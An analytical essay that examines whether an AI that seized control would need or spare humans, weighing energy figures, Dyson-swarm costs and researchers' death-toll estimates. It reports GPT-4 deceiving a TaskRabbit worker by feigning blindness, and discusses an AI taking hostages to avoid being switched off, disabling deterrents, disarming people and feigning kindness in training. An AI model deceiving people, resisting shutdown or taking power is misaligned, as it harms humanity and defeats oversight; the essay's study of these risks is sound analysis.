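In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people alive as a source of power. This would waste energy, because people get all their energy from food and return only part of it. A fit labourer can deliver about 75 watts through an eight-hour day, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours in total. NASA's daily food allowance contains 3.5 kilowatt-hours, so the machines would get back about a sixth of that energy. Burning the same food in a power station would yield roughly twice as much.

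Body heat is even less useful. An ideal engine running between a body at 37 °C and a room at 20 °C could turn at most 5.5% of the heat into work, or about 8 watts per person. The machines would get far more energy by replacing the crops that feed people with solar panels, since a crop typically turns about 1% of the sunlight it receives into food, while a panel turns about 20% into electricity.

The brain is a better candidate, because it runs on only about 20 watts. An Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at 700 watts. By the estimates that Restrepo cites, imitating one brain would take between 10 and 1,000 of these chips, which would draw 350 to 35,000 times as much power as the brain. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ calculations per second, based on an estimate for early 2023. That would be enough to imitate between 1,000 and 100,000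 brains.

But the estimates describe the computing power needed to imitate a brain, and nobody can use that power to run other software. Most people take a minute or more to multiply two four-digit numbers. For work that AI already does well, machines often use less energy than people, even though their hardware is less efficient. A typical short chatbot answer takes less than one watt-hour of electricity, while a person who spends half an hour writing the same thing uses 50 watt-hours or more of food energy. Long tasks by AI agents can use far more energy than a short answer, so people may still use less for some kinds of work.

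An AI that wanted the brain's efficiency could also grow neurons outside the human body. In 2022 researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs and their colleagues reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons in a dish had improved somewhat at the video game Pong. The company has since begun selling a small computer that contains living human neurons. These devices are far less capable than ordinary chips, and their cells need warmth, nutrients and oxygen and survive for only months. If the technology improved, it would give AI a use for living tissue and the sugar to feed it, but not for cities or forests.

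### Helpers, informants and hostages

An AI without a body can already get people to do things for it. In safety tests before GPT-4's release, testers told it to hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind, as Salib and Goldstein recount. This shows that an AI may not need to control its workers or even tell them who they are working for. It doesn't show that the model wanted human helpers, because the testers had chosen the task. A cooperative person would be most valuable to an AI that had few robots and was still hiding from the authorities.

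People also have knowledge that machines lack, such as the unwritten skills of chip engineers, and recordings of people controlling machines already help to train robots. Unlike labour, though, most information has to be collected only once. The cameras that Davidson and Hadshar imagine for directing workers would make them more productive, but would also record how to do the work, which could help to make the workers unnecessary. An AI might go on learning from human behaviour for as long as there were people to observe, but it's not clear why it would need billions of them.

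Hostages are useful only if somebody will give something up to protect them. During a conflict, an AI could threaten a city to stop a government from cutting off the AI's electricity. After a takeover, no human government would have anything left to offer, so people would probably stop being useful as hostages unless other AIs or outside parties would make concessions to keep them alive. An AI could also keep hostages alive without keeping them free or comfortable.

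People could try a threat of their own, such as the "dead hand" system that Salib and Goldstein mention, which would automatically destroy resources an AI wanted if the AI attacked. The AI would then have less to gain from fighting, but it might find a way to disable the system. The threat would also give the AI a reason to disarm people before doing anything else.

### Reasons to want people out of the way

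People could be worse than useless to an AI if they might switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating with them, the model predicts conflict. If it would do worse by fighting them, peace is stable, but so is mutual attack, because neither side wants to be the only one that holds back. Human labour helps make cooperation the better choice for an AI that people trust, as long as the AI would lose more by going without that labour than it would gain in safety.

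People could also build another AI. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build a new one. He uses this to argue that companies won't stop at unambitious systems, but it also means that an AI that wanted only a small solar farm might still act against people to stop them from creating a rival that wanted everything. The people best able to build that rival would include the chip engineers and programmers whose skills the first AI needed most.

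But removing this danger wouldn't require killing everyone. Nobody can train a powerful AI without large numbers of advanced chips, so an AI that controlled the factories and data centres could stop people from training one. It would have to keep watching for secret projects, which would take some effort. People would also be much less dangerous to the AI after a takeover than during one, so the fighting may be the greatest risk to them.

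### Some people, for a while

An AI could need human workers without needing most of humanity. The energy industry employs about 76 million people worldwide and chipmaking perhaps 2 or 3 million, which together is about 1% of everyone alive. Those workers rely on farmers, doctors, builders and many others, but even if each worker needed five other people, the total would be under 500 million, or about 6% of humanity. An AI that had taken control could in principle keep those people and abandon the rest, although it would be hard to get good work from people whose relatives it was letting die.

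Those workers would give some protection to everyone else. An AI that needed them in mines, ports and power stations around the world would find it much easier to leave the air breathable than to seal every workplace. The same goes for keeping the climate tolerable outdoors. Farmland and rivers far from any workforce would get less protection, because the AI would need only enough food and clean water for the people it employed. This protection would end when robots replaced the last workers, unless Lovelock was right that machines would also need the living world to keep the planet cool.

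People might stop being useful to human rulers even sooner. Binder notes that governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and that this has helped keep governments accountable. A government with automated factories and weapons would need neither, so it could ignore its people, as some oil-rich rulers already can. Workers would have bargaining power only while the machines and their owners still needed their help. During that time they could, for example, refuse to build robots until they had secure rights to land and income.

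## Whether an AI would spare Earth if that cost it little

Once robots could do all the work, people would survive only if advanced AI left them alone. By leaving people, or Earth, intact, an AI would give up a share of the resources it could otherwise have. Nearly every estimate of that share is tiny. The dispute is over whether an AI would spare anyone even if it gave up so little by doing so.

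### Seventy-seven dollars

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the builders of a Dyson swarm could leave Earth its share and keep almost all of the light. Some enthusiasts for fast AI progress conclude that superintelligence would leave people alone because the Solar System is so big. Yudkowsky disagrees, comparing Earth's share of sunlight to the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods group LVMH, was worth about $170 billion, so that share would be about $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

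Yudkowsky says the analogy refutes only the inference that the Solar System's size would keep people safe from an AI that doesn't care about them. Leaving a gap in the swarm would make the AI slightly worse off, so an AI that cared about nothing on Earth would have no reason to leave one. If Arnault spent $77 on a cookie, his wanting it would explain the purchase much better than his $170 billion would.

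An AI that did care about people wouldn't need much of the Solar System to keep them alive. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes perhaps a hundred times as much light, which is still only about 1/2,000 of what Earth receives.

The analogy therefore doesn't rule out that an AI would care slightly. Readers raised this point in comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong. One noted that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, over a million times the sum in the analogy. Yudkowsky answers that if Arnault gave $77 each to things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

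But people wouldn't be a random cause to an AI they had built. Another reader compares them to the founder of a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault seizes the company, expands it until it makes $170 billion a year, and the founder asks to keep receiving the $77. This comparison fits people's position better than the one with the stranger. But it relies on Arnault's human sense of fairness, and the dispute is about whether an AI would have anything similar.

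To explain why an AI would take even the last sliver of sunlight, Yudkowsky compares it to the chess program Stockfish, whose search for winning positions makes it contest every pawn. A reader replies with HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its makers trained it only to win, and it prolongs games once a win is assured. When they penalised long games, it either didn't change or played worse. HexHex is a fair counterexample to the idea that training always produces tenacity, but it plays a game that ends, unlike an AI pursuing an open-ended goal.

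### A gap for Earth

The figure of $77 counts only the light that would hit Earth, and a real swarm might have to give up much more. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, points out that the gap has to move with Earth. Collectors that could steer out of the way would lose only about 5 parts in ten billion. If they couldn't steer, their builders would have to keep collectors out of the whole ring that the gap sweeps out in a year, which Drescher puts at about 4 parts in 100,000 of the swarm.

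Both of Drescher's figures treat the Sun as a point, but from Earth it is a disc, and a collector in front of any part of it blocks some light. Drescher's ring would leave only a thin strip of the Sun visible from Earth, which would get less than 1% of its normal sunlight. To leave the whole disc visible, the gap would have to be about 860,000 km across at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A ring that wide would take up 0.7% of the swarm.

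The ring would also be hard to keep clear. Every orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of Earth's orbit or lies in it, so only collectors that hovered on the pressure of sunlight could stay out of the ring. It would be simpler for collectors in ordinary orbits to turn edge-on whenever they passed in front of the disc.

| How Earth gets its light | Share of the Sun's output given up | Same share of $170 billion |
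|---|---|---|
| The AI gives up only the light that would hit Earth | 4.5 in 10 billion | $77 |
| Collectors turn edge-on in front of the Sun's disc | 1.4 in 100,000 | $2.3 million |
| Empty ring, with the Sun treated as a point | 4 in 100,000 | $7 million |
| Empty ring that shows the whole disc | 7 in 1,000 | $1.3 billion |

A second layer of collectors farther out could recover most of the light in the lower rows, because nearly all of it misses Earth.

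Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight wouldn't be enough to protect Earth, as one of Yudkowsky's readers noticed. The swarm's waste heat would reach Earth as infrared, carrying about as much energy as Earth now gets from the sun. Together with the sunlight, it would warm Earth's surface to an average of around 70 °C. The builders would have to point their radiators away from Earth or shield it with a filter that reflected infrared. They would also have to maintain the gap. Drescher notes that collectors fail and drift, so a swarm designed to spare Earth would gradually darken it if the AI lost interest.

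Even the largest loss in the table would matter little to an AI that could leave the Solar System. Sparing Earth would mostly delay it. An industry that doubled every year would make up a 0.7% loss of energy in about four days. The Sun is also only one of perhaps 10²² stars that such an AI could try to reach.

### What a month is worth

In response to Soares's point about a head start, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Most of this gain would come from speed, because an AI that wanted people alive would have to slow its industry enough to keep Earth livable. Christiano guessed that this would delay the AI by more like a month than a year.

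Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, makes it possible to put a price on such a delay. The region that anything leaving Earth at the speed of light could ever reach now has a radius *r* of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are today, and it shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

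ΔV/V ≈ 3Δr/r = 3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies out of 20 billion. A month's delay therefore means losing about a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 60 billion. The proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Matching estimate |
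|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | Low end of Christiano's range |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | Greenblatt's likely upper limit for keeping people alive |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | Greenblatt's very likely upper limit |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion | High end of Christiano's range |
| 5,000 years | 1 in a million | None |

Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt shows how he arrived at a month, but the limit on waste heat allows a rough check. To keep the planet livable, an industry that doubled every year would have to stop growing on Earth before its ninth doubling rather than at about the twelfth. Even if it couldn't make up any of that growth in space, it would be delayed by only about four years, which at Ord's rate means a loss of less than a billionth. So the guess of a month could be far too low without changing the conclusion much.

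Losing a quarter of a galaxy means losing billions of stars, but an AI that valued human survival at even a ten-billionth of everything else it could get would still do better to wait the month.

### Earth, shelters or scanned brains

An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth as it is. Greenblatt distinguishes three levels of sparing:

- **Earth intact.** The AI avoids catastrophic damage to the environment, probably at a cost of less than a billionth of its resources.
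- **People in shelters.** The AI boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive indoors, which costs less.
- **People as uploads.** The AI scans people's brains and runs them as software, which might cost around a trillionth or even less.

Shelters would use very little of a Dyson swarm's power. If growing a person's food under lamps took 10 kilowatts, feeding everyone would use about four times as much power as humanity uses now, but only two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. Shelters would still need resources, though, and one of Yudkowsky's readers points out that air and food would stop being free once machines were taking Earth apart. An AI willing to spend only a dollar to keep someone alive might therefore let that person die.

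The levels that require fewer resources are a reason to worry about an AI that cared only slightly, because it might choose whichever version of what it cared about required the least. If it wanted human minds to continue, it could scan people's brains and then use the planet. It would leave the forests and oceans alone only if it cared about those too, or about what people wanted.

People also disagree about whether a person who is uploaded survives in any sense that matters. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it after reflection. Soares has said that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. Forecasters could therefore disagree about whether a future full of uploads counts as survival or extinction.

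### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People already spend much more than that on protecting the environment, on the welfare of strangers and even on respecting gods they don't believe in. He argues that an AI with preferences as varied as these might easily care about people too.

Christiano argued in the discussion under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that training could give an AI such preferences. Today's systems learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and training rewards them for treating people well. Some of that kindness might last, much as people kept some concern for animals after becoming far more powerful than them.

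Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from particular facts about human evolution that AI training doesn't share. For example, people had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed what, and they used empathy to predict what others would do. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like an unlikely accident, because another kind of mind could lack some of them and have others instead. He finds it more convincing when Yudkowsky argues that evolution shaped people's feelings before they could calculate when kindness would benefit them, whereas developers keep training AI as it becomes smarter. But this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

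Christiano seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, since he is defending only a modest probability of a very weak preference. Still, an AI that behaves kindly in training may have learned only that kindness gets rewarded, and it would lose that reason to be kind once it had taken control.

Other parties might also give an AI a reason to spare people. Greenblatt mentions aliens that the AI might eventually meet, some of whom might trade for humans or think better of an AI that had spared them. He also mentions acausal trade, in which two parties that can't communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. For instance, a human civilisation elsewhere that had kept control of its AI might use some of its resources to further the goals of AIs that it expected to have spared their makers.

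A related idea is that the AI couldn't be sure it had really won, because someone might be running it in a simulation to see how it treated its creators. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggests that an AI would put the chance of this above 4.5 in ten billion, so leaving Earth some sunlight would be an easy precaution. The argument works only if the AI expects the testers to reward mercy, and they might reward something else or nothing.

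Soares accepts that kind aliens might one day buy stored copies of human minds. But he doubts that distant parties would spend their limited resources on humans when they might want so many other things. Greenblatt answers that if even a small fraction of them did, that could be enough. Nobody has evidence about what aliens want, so this part of the case for mercy is much more speculative than the part about training.

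### Why a little care might not be enough

Ord's calculation assumes an extremely patient AI. An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would count a month's delay as a loss of about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the loss Ord's rate implies. Greenblatt worries about any AI that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of a little over 0.001% a year reaches that threshold, and many governments use rates of several per cent when deciding whether to build a road. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would also be less interested in a slow takeover and more willing to accept a deal with people, which reduces the danger somewhat.

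An AI could lose even more from a month's delay if it were competing with other AIs. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long-term future*, a forum post about settling space, expects everyone with self-copying industry to expand as fast as possible or fall far behind. If industry doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month would end up about 6% smaller than a rival that didn't. If industry doubled every month, it would end up half the rival's size. An AI that far behind might lose a war, and with it everything it hoped to gain from the other galaxies.

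So sparing Earth could be a tiny sacrifice for AIs as a group but ruin any one of them that did it alone, much as in Critch's story of automated companies. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs that could make and enforce agreements would avoid the problem, since they could all accept the same month's delay.

An AI might also care slightly about people but never get round to helping them. Greenblatt observes that human organisations hardly ever act on very low priorities that don't fit with the rest of their work, even when doing so would take very few resources. In 2008, for example, Australia had a recovery plan for the Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent that lived on a single tiny island, but it carried out little of the plan, and the animal is now extinct. Greenblatt thinks this sort of neglect is plausible but unlikely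 in an AI, which might handle small tasks better than people do.

An AI could also care about people in a way that doesn't keep them alive. In the discussion with Christiano, one commenter would spend a large part of his money to end factory farming, yet wouldn't mind a future without any chickens. Soares thinks an AI that cared about something human-like might get more of it by replacing people than by keeping them. Another commenter expects an AI's kindness to change beyond recognition as the AI thinks its values through. Someone replied that a kind AI would foresee this and steer its thinking towards results that were still kind. But people sometimes reason their way to moral views that horrify others, without feeling that anything has gone wrong.

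An AI might want something worse than death for people. A reader asks why, if a trillionth of an AI's motivation could be concern for the weak, a trillionth couldn't be enjoyment of power over them. Christiano accepts that an AI could care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He rejects only the claim that it would probably care so little about them that it would kill them for their atoms.

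### Estimates of how many people would die

Several researchers have made numerical estimates, most of which assume a takeover, in which misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what its developers intended) gains effectively all power over events on Earth. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, but he explains how he reached his estimates.

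| Step, given a takeover | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| The AI has at least a slight motivation to keep people alive | 85% |
| A slight motivation isn't enough | 20% |
| The AI has a strong motivation to keep people alive | 30% |
| Industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people | 25% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| The AI actively wants people dead, or something as bad, and everyone dies | 4% |
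| The takeover itself kills everyone, if industry doesn't | 5% |
| Everyone dies, from any cause | 25% |

Multiplying 85% by the 80% chance that slight motivation is enough gives 68%, which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. He lowers the 20% chance that it isn't enough to 15%, because a strong motivation, which he defines as more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about, would overcome most of the obstacles. That would leave a chance of nearly 30% that industry kills most people, which he reduces to 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. To estimate the average share of people who die, he assumes that 35% die in the 75% of cases where humanity survives. This adds about 26 percentage points to the 25% chance that everyone dies.

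Industrial expansion accounts for well over half of Greenblatt's extinction risk, and that part depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care even slightly. A reader of the notes can't honestly put that chance above 10 to 15%. Using 12% instead of 85% lowers the chance that care exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%. Two people who agree about the physics, the length of the delay and the value of galaxies could still disagree this much because they guess differently about an AI's motives.

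Christiano thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He separately guessed a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one, which also gives 50%. His figure is therefore the probability that most people die, whereas Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of people killed.

The researcher John Clark Levin thinks a moderate death toll is unlikely. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans were starting to boil, so an AI would either lose or have to remove the threat for good. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. The comparison is doubtful because plagues and wars often kill an intermediate share of people. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, at least against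 the idea that people would passively let industry heat the planet until it killed them.

Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover outcomes with and without a takeover. Levin's only figure conditional on takeover is expected deaths of about 89% of people. If half of humanity dies in the 8% case, the first two groups together give (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89%.

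In that arithmetic, every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If 10 percentage points were moved from the 63% to takeovers that killed hardly anyone, expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 70%. Levin's estimate is higher than Greenblatt's partly because it assigns no probability to such takeovers.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. SSC Podcast (2023) lists Yudkowsky's overall estimate of doom as above 90% and Christiano's as 10 to 20%. They disagree less than these figures suggest about what an AI would do after winning, because Christiano's lower figure also reflects the chance that no takeover happens. Soares says he isn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humans in an alien zoo, but he rarely mentions such outcomes because they seem unlikely and wouldn't comfort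 most people.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Assumes a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people die on average | Yes |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die | Yes |
| Levin | 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant | No |
| Levin | 89% of people die on average | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Above 90% chance of doom | No |

These forecasts are summaries of opinion, because there are no past takeovers to check them against. Agreement between them is weak evidence, since the forecasters have read and answered one another for years. The numbers are more useful for showing where forecasters disagree, as the 85% does, and for catching mistakes such as confusing the overall risk with the risk if an AI takes over. They also show that an AI needing few resources to spare Earth doesn't settle whether it would, since Greenblatt estimates that it would take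 less than a billionth of the AI's resources and still expects half of humanity to die.

The forecasters don't think these differences should much change what people do. Greenblatt says that expecting 25% of people to die instead of 90% probably shouldn't change anyone's actions, because a takeover would leave humanity powerless even if everyone lived. Christiano says a 50% chance of being killed is practically as alarming as a 95% chance, and he objects to the higher number only because he thinks it is wrong.
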